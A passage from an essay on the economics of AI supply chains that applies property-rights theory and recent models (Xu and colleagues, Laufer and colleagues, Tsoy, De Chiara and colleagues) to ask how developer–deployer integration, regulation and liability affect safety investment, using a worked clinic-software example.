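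More generally, a merger leads the owner to invest more and the other side to invest less, while separate owners each invest a moderate amount. In Grossman and Hart's version, the owner may invest too much because it gives some weight to a fallback in which it runs everything to suit itself. A merger makes most sense when one side's investment matters far more than the other's.

For AI, this favours a developer that buys its deployer if the most important precautions happen in training, which only the developer can do. It favours separate firms, or a deployer that buys its developer, if safety depends more on knowing particular users. Databricks, a data-platform company, bought the model-training company MosaicML in 2023. On this theory, this kind of purchase strengthens the incentive to improve the product and weakens the incentive of the people who train the model. Xu and colleagues mention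 the deal as an example of integration, but neither they nor anyone they cite measured its effect on product improvement or model training.

The figures in the table leave out harm to patients. Neither firm would build a filter that protects only people outside both firms, even if ownership moved from one to the other.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, point out that an owner can dismiss individual workers, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. An integrated developer could therefore replace a careless head of monitoring and keep everyone else, but it could also replace one who reported too many problems.

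The theory applies less well when the important asset is people. Grossman and Hart note that a client who buys a one-lawyer firm may get no more from the lawyer than before. A company that buys an AI lab may gain little control over researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains only why individuals own assets. The large AI developers belong mostly to shareholders who do none of the training or monitoring, so the link between ownership and effort is weaker than in the clinic example.

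A merger might also improve monitoring less than one would expect. Grossman and Hart assume that an owner can observe only as much in a subsidiary as it could in a separate company, because a contract can provide for the same audits. If so, a model maker that bought the clinic software firm would be no better able to see whether staff read their alerts or click them away. Anthropic's storage rule for Claude Fable 5 fits this assumption, since Anthropic got AWS to keep and review records without owning AWS. In a footnote, though, Grossman and Hart allow that a contract may leave the right to audit unspecified, in which case ownership would bring information as well as control.

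### The access fee and the choice of model

A separate deployer usually has to pay for access to the model. When two firms in a chain each add a profit margin, customers pay more and buy less than they would from a single firm, a problem economists call the double mark-up. A per-use access fee can reduce quality in a similar way. If the clinic software firm earns $5 from each extra unit of use but passes $2.50 of it to the model maker, it will make only improvements that cost at most $2.50 per extra unit they bring in. A merged firm would keep the whole $5, as would a separate firm that paid a flat annual fee, which does not rise with use.

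Xu and colleagues weigh this advantage of integration against a disadvantage, losing the freedom to use another developer's model. In the first of two periods, only the incumbent developer sells access to a model. In the second, an entrant offers a rival model. The deployer chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting a model for its product. More effort makes the product better, so people use it more. The deployer's revenue is θQ, where θ is the revenue from each unit of use. Its adaptation cost in the first period is cQ²/(1 + η), where c scales the cost and η, or openness, measures how much the developer's documents, tools and permissions ease adaptation.

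If the deployer pays an access fee of w per unit of use, its best choice of effort is Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c. A merged firm pays no fee, so it chooses Q = (1 + η)θ/2c. In the paper's main illustration, revenue (θ) is 5, cost (c) is 1, maximum openness (η) is 1.5, and the fee (w) is either 2.5 or 0.5. If experience with a model does not make it easier to adapt later, a separate incumbent charges the high fee, publishes as much as it can and accepts that the deployer will leave. First-period effort is then 3.125. Integration doubles it to 6.25, because the merged firm keeps 5 from each unit of use, while a separate deployer keeps 2.5.

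In the second period, however, the separate deployer switches to the entrant, which charges only 0.5. The entrant's openness and the material the incumbent published earlier both make the entrant's model easier to adapt, so effort rises to about 14.1. The merged firm has to keep using its own model, and its effort stays at 6.25. Over both periods the merged firm earns 31.25, while the two separate firms would together earn about 43.4, so they would have no financial reason to merge on these terms.

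Xu and colleagues also consider a merged firm that can use the entrant's model as well as its own. The table applies their formulas to the same numbers and adds the case of a separate deployer under an exclusive licence that keeps the high fee in both periods.

| Arrangement, without learning from experience | First-period effort | Second-period effort |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, free to switch | 3.1 | 14.1 |
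| Merged, must use its own model | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Merged, free to use the rival's model | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| Separate, under an exclusive licence | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Common ownership with a free choice of model does best in both periods, and the merged firm's profit rises to about 47.3. The loss in the main comparison therefore comes from the paper's restriction to one model, which a firm in this position would do better to drop.

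The restriction can become less costly with experience, because a deployer that has used a model heavily knows how it tends to fail and can adapt it again at lower cost. In the paper, the later cost of adapting the incumbent's model is divided by 1 + k × first-period use, where k is the strength of this learning. A merged firm learns more because it uses the model more in the first period.

Xu and colleagues prove that integration becomes better than separation once k passes a threshold, with separate thresholds for the firms' joint profit, the benefit to users and total welfare. In the illustration, the merged firm earns about 31.25 + 97.7k, which exceeds the separate firms' joint profit of 43.4 once k passes about 0.124. The corresponding thresholds are about 0.172 for users and 0.176 for total welfare, which includes the entrant. The merged firm's experience must therefore cut the cost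 of a given improvement by about 44% before the two companies gain from merging, and by about 52% before users do. When k is between 0.124 and 0.172, a merger would benefit the companies but leave their users worse off.

If the merged firm is free to use the entrant's model, it does so until k reaches about 0.164. Beyond that point it prefers its own model, even though the entrant's would still give users a better product. The firm ignores the losses to both users and the entrant.

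When k is above 0.192, a separate incumbent tries to keep the deployer from switching to a rival. It publishes less, because the material would help the deployer adapt the rival's model. Openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3, and the deployer's first-period effort falls to about 1.6. Once k passes 0.237, the incumbent also lowers its fee, and openness recovers to about 1.1. A merged firm has no reason to withhold material from its own product team. Integration does better on all three measures for k from 0.192 up to 0.267, the highest value the paper considers here.

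The low second-period effort under integration also depends on the main version's assumption that the published material helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model but gives no lasting help with the incumbent's. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for separate firms. If the same change applies to a merged firm with no learning, its second-period effort reaches the separate deployer's level once the material is about 83% as useful for the incumbent's model as for the entrant's. They do not estimate this ratio or k, but they describe an experiment that could measure k by giving teams different amounts of practice with a model.

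The theory is about effort spent adapting a product, so applying it to safety is an inference. The inference is reasonable for guardrails that stop wrong doses, because doctors' offices will use a more accurate assistant more. It fails for a filter that protects only third parties, because that doesn't increase use. The theory also leaves out how safe the rival models are. A deployer that switches to whichever model is cheaper to adapt might be leaving a careful developer for a careless one.

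Openness affects safety more directly, because the paper counts evaluation tools as part of openness. A developer that withholds these tools to keep a deployer from leaving also makes it harder for that deployer to test the model.

### The power to refuse

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a very different case for separation, based on the power to slow AI down. If chips, operating systems, training data, base models and fine-tuning each came from a different company, any of those companies could become alarmed and refuse to cooperate. It could not stop all progress, but it could make progress harder for the rest. If a single company did everything, the outcome would depend on that company's caution.

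If each of the five companies independently has a 30% chance of being cautious, the chance that at least one is cautious is 83%, compared with 30% for a single company. But some precautions, such as a shared system for tracing stolen accounts, need every company to cooperate. If only cautious companies would join, the chance that all five do is about 0.2%. Dividing power this way makes it easy to block a dangerous project, but it can also make it very hard to agree on a safeguard. For instance, Microsoft resisted Anthropic's storage rule.

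AI Impacts also assumes only one company at each stage, so the others cannot replace a company that refuses, though today they usually can. If the clinic software firm rejected a new model as unsafe, the model maker could sell it to another software firm, and the refusal might do more to hurt the clinic software firm than to delay the model.

Even a firm that nobody can replace might accept payment to drop its objection. Suppose an update would earn the model maker $4 million, cost the clinic software firm $1 million and do $6 million of harm to patients. The clinic software firm has the right to refuse the update, but if the model maker pays it $2.5 million to agree, both firms come out $1.5 million ahead. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the two sides always settle on whatever is best for them jointly, so ownership would affect the size of the payment but not whether the update goes ahead.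 The right to refuse protects patients only if the clinic software firm stands to lose more than the model maker would gain, or if its managers care enough about patients to turn the money down. Real negotiations are slower and sometimes break down, so a refusal is more likely to stop an update in practice than in the theory.

Refusing may also become harder over time. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, which reported that investing in prompts, guardrails and automated workflows can make switching models more expensive. A deployer that has put a lot of work into guardrails for one model may therefore find it especially hard to switch to another.

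The main reply in favour of integration is that a careful company can act without persuading partners. AI Impacts accepts that vertical integration makes it easier to act alone, but treats this as a danger because the company might not be careful. A careful company can use the same freedom to delay a product or withdraw a model at once. Anthropic could cut off Claude Fable 5 in its own app, but had to ask AWS to do so on Amazon Bedrock. Whether outside checks are worth more than the freedom to act alone therefore depends on how careful the developer is. Someone who cannot tell has to weigh the harm from a needless delay against the harm from a bad release.

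A separate deployer may also know too little to judge a model. The clinic software firm can count wrong doses in its own product, but it does not see the training data, and it probably employs nobody who could tell whether the model would help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. A contract could give it the developer's test results, but not the expertise to interpret them. The developer's own safety team has that expertise, but the developer can dismiss its members individually, a power Hart and Moore attribute to owners. The developer cannot dismiss the clinic software firm's staff, though they may worry about losing access to the model. A large cloud company is probably better placed than either to check a model independently, since it can afford its own experts and has other models to sell.

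### Partnerships between a merger and a contract

Many large AI companies have ties that go beyond an ordinary contract but stop short of a merger. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic (Vipra and Korinek, 2024, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*). Xu and colleagues report that the resulting 2025 study documented differences in equity, revenue sharing, control and exclusivity. A partner has only some of the rights that a full owner would have, and these rights affect safety investment in different ways.

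A company that owns equity in another shares in its losses, but only slightly if the stake is small. In the earlier example, a dose-checking filter cost $1 million and saved the clinic software firm $0.5 million and the model maker $0.7 million. If the clinic software firm owned 9% of the model maker, roughly Amazon's stake in Anthropic, its benefit from the filter would rise by $63,000 to $563,000, and it still wouldn't buy the filter. It would need a stake of about 71% to break even.

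Revenue sharing acts like an access fee. Whoever improves the product keeps only part of what the improvement earns, so a partnership can leave the double mark-up in place. Control rights come closest to ownership, but they help safety only if they cover decisions such as when to release a model or whose access to cut off.

The effect of exclusivity depends on which side it restricts. A deployer that may use only one developer's model has no alternative and pays the fee, as in the last row of the table above. A developer that may sell through only one deployer cannot easily get round that deployer's refusal, which is the situation AI Impacts has in mind. Microsoft's exclusive licence for OpenAI's technology may have given it some power of this kind. If so, it lost much of that power when the licence became non-exclusive.

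Partners can also divide particular assets between them. Grossman and Hart apply their theory to American insurance, where the important asset is the list of policyholders. Whoever owns the list can keep selling to those customers after the insurer and the agent stop working together. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in life insurance. Grossman and Hart attribute the difference to how much the agent's effort matters. Car owners renew often and may leave after bad service, so the agent's effort matters a great deal and the agent needs the protection of owning the list. Holders of whole-life policies seldom switch, so the agent's effort matters less. Grossman and Hart also discuss a rival explanation based on advertising, so the figures are consistent with their theory but don't confirm it.

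In AI, the closest equivalents to the list are the customer relationship and the records of use, and AWS holds both on Amazon Bedrock. The theory implies that AWS therefore has a stronger incentive to look after the customers who use Claude there, and Anthropic a weaker one, than if Anthropic served them directly. This would encourage AWS to prevent fraud against its customers more than to protect people who aren't its customers.

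Safety know-how can also be an asset. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj list six assets that help companies build and improve general-purpose models, including safety and governance procedures, computing power and private data. They expect large companies to keep tight control of these assets and warn that concentrated control over models could weaken the incentive to innovate in applications. A company whose safety procedures give it a commercial advantage has good reason to invest in them, but also to keep them to itself. A partnership could give a smaller developer access to such procedures without a merger.

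Cloud companies often have several partners. By early 2024 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, Inflection AI and Mistral, according to Vipra and Korinek, while Anthropic had money from Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. One defence of these arrangements is that cloud companies supply money and computing power while the labs supply expertise, and neither has to commit to a single partner. A deployer with several suppliers can replace a model it considers unsafe, but a developer with several clouds can sell a model that one of them has refused through the others.

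## Models of safety investment along the AI supply chain

In two recent models of the AI supply chain, a developer and the firms that deploy its model can all spend money on making the same product safer, and the developer anticipates how deployers will respond. Neither includes a developer that handles its own deployment, but the formulas can be used to work out what one would do. Common ownership of developer and deployer raises safety in one model whenever customers pay for safety, but in the other it can lead the developer to invest more and still leave the finished product less safe.

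### Two firms that share the revenue

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari added a regulator to the game from their earlier paper *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), in which a developer and then a deployer improve a product. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer, both or neither. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer decides how safe to make its model, and the deployer sees the result and decides how much safety to add. They then sell the product and divide the revenue. Either firm can drop out at its turn, in which case both earn nothing.

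In the simplest version, safety is the only thing customers pay for. The developer contributes x and the deployer y, giving the product a safety level of x + y. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, of which the developer receives a share δ. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution, so every extra unit costs more than the one before. The developer's profit is δr(x + y) − c₀x² and the deployer's is (1 − δ)r(x + y) − c₁y², where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is at each stage. Each firm adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its share of the added revenue, which gives x = δr/2c₀ and y = (1 − δ)r/2c₁.

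Suppose doctors' offices would pay $4 million a year for each unit of safety in the clinic assistant, both cost parameters are 1, and the model maker and the clinic software firm split the revenue evenly. Each firm then contributes 1 unit, the assistant reaches a safety level of 2, and each firm earns $3 million.

Laufer and colleagues' model can easily be extended to a single owner of both stages, a case they do not consider. The owner would keep all the revenue from each unit, so it would choose x = r/2c₀ and y = r/2c₁. In the example, it would choose 2 units at each stage and reach a safety level of 4, twice that of the separate firms. Its profit would be $8 million, compared with $6 million for the two firms together. Separate firms do too little safety work because each gets only half of the revenue from its own work, much as under a double mark-up.

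When both stages have the same costs, a single owner reaches twice the safety level of two separate firms, however they split the revenue. When the costs differ, a well-chosen split narrows the gap. If safety work costs the clinic software firm four times as much as it costs the model maker, the two firms maximise their joint profit by giving the model maker 80% of the revenue. They then reach a safety level of 1.7, compared with 2.5 for a single owner.

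A contract that specified each firm's contribution would make the merger unnecessary. With equal costs, the two firms could agree to contribute 2 units each, and each would earn $4 million. A promise alone would not be enough, because once the model maker had contributed its 2 units, the clinic software firm would earn $5 million by adding only 1 unit, leaving the model maker with $2 million. As in Hart's prison example, ownership matters for the part of the work that the firms cannot specify in a contract.

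The single owner's whole advantage also depends on r, the amount customers pay for safety. If they pay nothing, separate firms and a single owner both choose a safety level of zero. Laufer and colleagues have a fuller model, in which customers also pay for performance, that shows what ownership changes when customers pay nothing for safety. Suppose offices pay $4 million for each unit of performance and nothing for safety, work on one does not affect the cost of the other, and the law requires the finished product to have 1.6 units of safety. A separate model maker contributes none of it, and the clinic software firm spends $2.56 million to comply. A single owner divides the work between the two stages and reaches the same safety level for $1.28 million, half as much.

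The first case is closer to a safeguard against wrong doses, and the second to a filter that protects people outside the clinic from someone misusing a stolen clinic login.

### When a rule for deployers lowers safety

The model's best-known result is that a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe. In the example where customers pay for safety, suppose a regulator requires the clinic software firm to sell an assistant with a safety level of at least 1.6, when the level is already 2. The model maker now knows that the clinic software firm must make up any shortfall to sell at all. If the model maker contributes nothing, the clinic software firm will add all 1.6 units itself, because it still earns $0.64 million that way. The model maker's profit rises from $3 million to $3.2 million, and the assistant's safety level falls from 2 to 1.6.

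Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. Without the rule, the clinic software firm would have added only 1 unit however little the model maker contributed, so the model maker could not have done the same thing. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a rule to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient and places no duties on large suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that someone else will do a final inspection.

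The table shows how the same two firms respond to different rules, with the revenue split held at half each.

| Rule | Model maker adds | Clinic software firm adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit ($ million) | Clinic software firm's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| At least 1.6 from the clinic software firm's product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
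| At least 1.6 from the model maker's model | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| At least 2 from the model and 4 from the product | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The 1.6 rule would not change a single owner's choice, because the owner chooses a safety level of 4 anyway and has no other firm to leave the work to. Integration therefore prevents this kind of backfiring.

Minimum safety levels for both stages, shown in the last row of the table, bring the separate firms to exactly the safety level that a single owner would choose, and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm profits from doing its share because the law makes the other do its share too. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. The European Union's AI Act places duties on both developers and deployers, as Fast Company Middle East notes, though Laufer says there that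 the economic model does not measure the effect of any existing law. To get the result in the last row, a regulator would have to know the right minimums and be able to measure the safety of the AI model separately from that of the product.

Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, covered the version of the research that PNAS published in July 2026. The headline is broader than the result. In the example, only a minimum between 1.5 and 2 for the clinic software firm backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the model maker would lose too much revenue by withdrawing, and a higher one raises safety. The range widens as the model maker's share of revenue grows, starting at 1.75 for a 25% share and at about 1.26 for a 75% share.

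High minimums for the deployer alone have a different drawback. If the clinic software firm had to reach 3, the model maker would contribute just enough to keep it in business, leaving it with no profit. A real firm in that position might well leave the market.

Laufer and colleagues proved that, for every revenue split in which both firms receive something, some weak rule for the deployer backfires. In the fuller model, which includes performance, they proved the same result whenever the firms would spend money on both performance and safety without regulation. This covers products for which safety work makes performance cheaper, and products for which the two interfere with each other up to a certain point. Both proofs assume that costs rise with the square of the contribution.

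They also let the firms renegotiate the revenue split after learning of the rule, and found that some rules still backfired. Under the 1.6 rule, firms that chose the split that maximised their joint profit would cut the model maker's share to 40%. The model maker would then gain nothing by withdrawing, and safety would stay at 2. With splits chosen this way, only minimums between about 1.75 and 2 would backfire. The fall to 1.6 in the table therefore requires a split that the firms cannot easily renegotiate.

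### Several deployers that compete

A developer usually sells to many deployers, which often compete with each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer selling to rival deployers, such as travel agencies whose AI chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the model, the deployers' customers do not pay extra for safety, but accidents cost the deployer money through lost reputation or penalties. The developer bears none of that cost directly, except in an extension that makes it liable too.

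The developer first chooses how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Each deployer then decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the deployers decide how much to sell.

A deployer's own data suit its product, so they count in full. The developer's data are more general, so n units of them are worth only n^ρ units of the deployer's own, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the developer's data transfer. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the developer's data are worth 10 units of the deployer's. But every deployer benefits from the same 100 units.

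A deployer that adds k units of its own data has a safety level of k + n^ρ. Each unit of output then costs the deployer a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how costly a lack of safety data is, and β measures how quickly more data reduce accidents. If β is 1, doubling the safety level halves the part of the accident cost that training can remove. Tsoy takes the general form of this cost function from research on how AI models improve with more data.

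The deployer aims for safety level K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of its own data and A is the profit it loses when its costs rise. It adds K − n^ρ, or nothing if the developer's work already exceeds K. As long as the deployer still adds something, extra safety work by the developer does not make the finished product safer. It only saves the deployer money, because the deployer can reach K by buying less data.

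The developer can recover part of that saving through its fees. Tsoy assumes that each deployer bargains separately, taking the other deals as given, and that the developer gets a share φ of the deal's value to the deployer. With a flat fee and m deployers, the developer collects n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)) units of data, where λₚ is its cost per unit. A company that owned the developer and all the deployers would keep the whole saving, so φ would equal 1. With equal bargaining power (φ = 0.5) and ρ at 0.5, the separate developer collects a quarter as much data as the single owner would.

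This is a form of hold-up, because the developer does its safety work before the bargaining starts. The deployers would together pay more for a safer model, but one-to-one bargaining does not lead them to do so.

Charging by use makes the problem worse because it raises a deployer's cost of each sale and so loses the deployer business to rivals. With five deployers that compete closely, each dollar the developer receives this way costs a deployer about $1.41. The separate developer then collects only about an eighth as much as the single owner. Anthropic mostly charges by use, so the per-use version is more realistic in this respect.

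### One owner for the developer and all its deployers

Tsoy also worked out which investments would maximise the combined profits of the developer and all the deployers. A single owner of all these firms would presumably choose the same investments, but the paper describes them as the result of coordination and does not discuss mergers.

Competition makes deployers aim for more safety than such an owner would. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can cut its prices and win customers from other agencies. An owner of all the agencies would not gain from this switching, because the customers would only move from one of its businesses to another. Separate deployers aim for a safety level [(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)]^(1/(1+β)) times the owner's, where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can substitute one deployer's product for another's. The table gives this ratio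 when β is 1.

| Substitutability (γ) | 2 deployers | 5 deployers | 10 deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The ratio rises with the number of deployers partly because the owner sets a lower safety target when there are more of them. Separate deployers also set lower targets, since each sells less and has less to lose from accidents. When γ is 0.8, going from five deployers to ten cuts each one's target by about 22%.

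The table uses Tsoy's formulas to show how the two effects combine in an example with five clinic software firms. It assumes that γ is 0.8, ρ is 0.5, β is 1, fees are flat and bargaining power is equal. It also assumes that a unit of safety data costs a clinic software firm eight times as much as it costs the model maker, and that accident costs would lead a single owner to aim for a safety level of 30. The eightfold cost difference and the safety level of 30 are invented.

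| Arrangement | Developer's safety data | Value to each product | Added in deployment | Final safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model maker and five deployers | 100 | 10 | 47 | 57 |
| One owner of all six firms | 400 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Five competing firms, each training and deploying its own model | 16 each | 4 | 53 | 57 |

When one company owns both the developer and the deployer, the developer's safety data quadruple, but the finished products are barely half as safe. Someone who compared only the developers' safety budgets would wrongly conclude that single ownership makes the products safer.

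A single owner both joins training to deployment and ends the competition between deployers. The last row, which Tsoy does not consider, helps to separate these two changes. When five integrated firms compete, each still has a reason to win customers from the rest, so the final safety level stays at 57. On these assumptions, the whole fall from 57 to 30 comes from the loss of competition. Each integrated firm does less safety work in training than a shared developer would, because that work benefits one product instead of five, but its deployment team makes up the difference.

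Real integrated developers look more like the last row than the middle one. OpenAI's ChatGPT competes with Google's Gemini app, and no company owns every product built on AI models. The result for a single owner is therefore more relevant to a market where one developer buys most of the deployers than to an ordinary merger. Neither paper examines the common intermediate case, in which a developer sells its own app and also supplies other firms whose products compete with it.

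In Tsoy's calculation, the single owner coordinates investments and fees, but its five businesses still compete on how much they sell. An actual owner would probably set sales as well. It would then raise prices, sell about 38% less, and aim for a safety level of about 38, while separate deployers would still aim about 1.5 times as high. Each use of the product would be more dangerous under the single owner than with separate firms, but because the owner would sell so much less, the total number of accidents that more training could have prevented would be about 7% lower.

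The comparison changes if the developer does so much safety work that deployers add none. Tsoy finds that this can happen when there are many deployers, because the developer can collect fees from all of them for the same work. Extra work by the developer then does make the product safer, and deployers will pay for it partly to compete with each other. With the five firms above, a separate developer would collect about 1.5 times as much safety data as a single owner of all six firms whose businesses still compete on sales. When deployers also do safety work, the separate developer collects only a quarter as much as that owner.

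### How much safety would be best

Safety data cost money, so a safety level above the single owner's may be too high. Tsoy compares the deployers' target with the level that maximises the combined benefit to firms and customers, a measure that excludes the harm accidents do to customers. In the five-firm example that level is about 53, so competing deployers are slightly above it at 57 and the single owner is well below it at 30.

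An appendix adds the harm to customers that firms do not pay for. If more training can prevent all of this harm, the best level passes 57 once the harm exceeds about 22% of what the same accidents cost the deployers. If the harm equals the deployers' cost, the best level is about 72, and even five firms in close competition would invest too little. If training cannot prevent the harm, the result partly reverses, because safer models lead firms to sell more and so cause more of that harm.

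This calculation would easily account for patients hurt by wrong doses, since that harm grows with use of the assistant. It would account less well for strangers attacked by someone with a stolen login, because one determined thief can do great harm with very little use.

### Why the models disagree about weak rules

In Tsoy's model, a weak rule for deployers never reduces safety. If the required safety level is below K, nothing changes. If it is above K, the finished product becomes safer and the developer invests at least as much as before, though a very strict rule could lead deployers to stop using AI.

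Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their using a simple cost function and not modelling competition or bargaining directly. The cost function seems to matter most. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does, unless a rule forces it to add more. A rule therefore gives the developer a new opportunity to leave a gap that the deployer will fill. Tsoy's deployers aim for a fixed final level of safety, so they fill any gap even without a rule, and requiring them to do so gives the developer no new opportunity. This doesn't depend on competition, since a deployer with hardly any competition would also aim for a fixed level.

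The timing of the bargaining also affects safety investment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on a revenue split before anyone invests, so a developer that leaves more work to the deployer bears none of the extra cost. In Tsoy's model, the firms bargain over the fee after the developer has done its work, and a developer that has done less gets a lower fee. This change alone would stop the minimum from backfiring in the earlier clinic example. If the model maker and the clinic software firm bargained over a flat fee after the model maker had done its part, and split the gain equally, they would reach a safety level of 3 without any rule. A minimum of up to 3 for the clinic software firm would then not lower safety. This contract would also close half the gap between the separate firms and a single owner.

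The two models also differ on the effect of safety requirements for developers. In the clinic example, requiring 1.6 units from the model maker raises the final safety level from 2 to 2.6. In the five-firm example, requiring the model maker to collect 400 units of data instead of 100 leaves the final level at 57, because the clinic software firms save money by cutting back by the same amount. A requirement would make the products safer only if it took the AI model past 57 without those firms' help.

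Much therefore depends on how deployers respond when a developer gives them a weaker model. They can compensate for some weaknesses. If a new model makes more mistakes about doses, the clinic software firm can have pharmacists check more of the replies. The firm can do much less if the model has learned how to break into hospital computers, and it may never find out. For that kind of weakness, the assumption that deployers will restore the same final level of safety looks too optimistic, and users would bear nearly the full effect of a developer's decision to invest less. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how deployers actually respond.

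### Harm that neither model counts

In both models, safety is a single quantity that the developer and deployer can each increase but not reduce. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer can make an AI model less safe by retraining it for its own purposes, especially if the weights are public. An integrated developer could forbid its product team to do this, but a developer that publishes its weights could not enforce such a ban on everyone who downloads them. Neither of the two models can be used to estimate how much this difference matters.

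Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become less frequent as training data increase. Laufer and colleagues do not exclude catastrophic risks, but every unit of safety in their model earns the same revenue, with no allowance for a rare disaster. This matters because a firm can sell well for years while running a small risk of a very large accident. Customers would not notice the risk, so they would not pay to reduce it, and competing deployers would lack the reasons to aim for high safety that they have in Tsoy's model.

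In both models, firms ignore harm to outsiders unless it damages a deployer's reputation or leads to a penalty. Merging the developer with the deployer would do little to change this.

Both papers also assume that a regulator can enforce a minimum perfectly. If developers tune their models to pass tests, as Curl and Rozenshtein fear, a rule covering both stages is much less attractive, because the deployer would be relying on a safety contribution the developer had not made. An integrated firm could also mislead the regulator this way, but it would have less reason to mislead its own product team.

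Tsoy argues that a rival developer or an open-weight alternative would lower the developer's fees without changing how much anyone invests, because it only gives deployers a better fallback in bargaining. This holds as long as deployers stay with the original developer. If the five clinic software firms switched to an open-weight model whose publisher did no further safety work, they would have to supply nearly all of the 57 units themselves. In the economic model they would do so, at greater expense, but only because it assumes that their own data can replace anything the developer leaves out.

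Neither model covers internal deployment. A developer that uses its own AI system to build the next one has no deployer to bargain with, no rival deployers to lose customers to, and no customers paying for that use to be safe.

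## Models of liability: who pays when a deployed model does harm

The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability law can make firms take harm to bystanders into account, which market pressure alone does not do. When one company both trains and deploys a model, it pays for the harm whichever stage was at fault. When two companies share the work, lawmakers and courts have to decide who pays, and their decision affects how careful each company is.

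### Accuracy that customers cannot see

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the developer or the operator of an AI system should pay when someone acts on a hallucination, a confident but false answer. Their operator is a professional who relies on the system, such as a doctor or a lawyer. In the clinic example, the operator would be the clinic software firm, whose pharmacists can check a reply before the firm tells a patient to change a dose. To be safe, the firm can also send the patient to a doctor instead.

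The developer can spend money on making its model more accurate. The operator knows how good the technology generally is, but not how much this developer has spent on accuracy. The operator can pay to check an answer, but a check catches only some hallucinations.

De Chiara and colleagues show that an operator that must pay for any harm checks and acts in the way that is best for everyone, given the model it has, because it weighs the whole harm against the cost of checking. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, since it owes no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement its customers can't see.

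If the developer pays instead, it improves the model until further improvement would cost more than it saves in damages. When nobody checks the answers, each unit of accuracy saves the developer qH/2, where q is the chance that the risky action would do harm and H is the size of that harm. The saving is halved because a hallucination is right by luck half the time. The operator now has only its reputation to lose, so it may act on a favourable answer without checking.

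De Chiara and colleagues plot a case that fits the clinic example. The clinic software firm earns 4 units of money when it tells a patient to change a dose. The change has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrong change costs the patient 20 and the firm 4 in lost reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers. Accuracy is the chance that an answer rests on sound information, and joint profit is what the two firms earn per use after compensating patients in full.

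| Starting accuracy | Who pays for harm | Final accuracy | Pharmacists check? | Harmful replies per 1,000 uses | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Operator | 50% | Yes | 15 | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 55 | 0.99 |
| 50% | One firm that is both | 64% | Yes | 11 | 1.33 |
| 80% | Operator | 80% | Yes | 6 | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 16 | 2.19 |
| 80% | One firm that is both | 94% | No | 10 | 2.22 |

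With a starting accuracy of 50%, operator liability gives the higher joint profit, because the pharmacists' checks prevent far more harm than the developer's improvements would. Developer liability gives the higher joint profit at 80%, and the switch comes at about 65%. As models improve, checks have fewer hallucinations to catch, so checking becomes less valuable and continued improvement of the model matters more.

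At 80%, developer liability leads to a higher joint profit than operator liability but also to nearly three times as many harmful replies. The profit is higher because the firm saves the cost of the checks and no longer throws away hallucinated answers that happened to be right. Someone who cared mainly about injuries might prefer operator liability at both levels.

Other versions of the model complicate the choice between developer and operator liability. If an activity is safe enough that the operator would go ahead on a favourable answer anyway, operator liability adds no useful checking, and developer liability is always better. If the operator's reputation matters a great deal, developer liability can make the operator too cautious. It may refuse to use an AI model because it knows it won't bother to check the answers, although it would have used and checked the same model if it were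 liable. Better checking by operators can also lead a developer to improve its AI model less than it should. If the developer expects operators to catch 80% of hallucinations, each improvement saves it only a fifth as much in damages.

A compromise would make the developer pay for harm only if the operator had checked the model's output. This gives the operator a reason to keep checking and the developer some reason to invest in safety, and it leaves fewer cases in which it is best to hold only the operator liable. But a court would have to establish that the check took place and sometimes what it found, and some operators would check only to escape liability.

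### If the developer is also the operator

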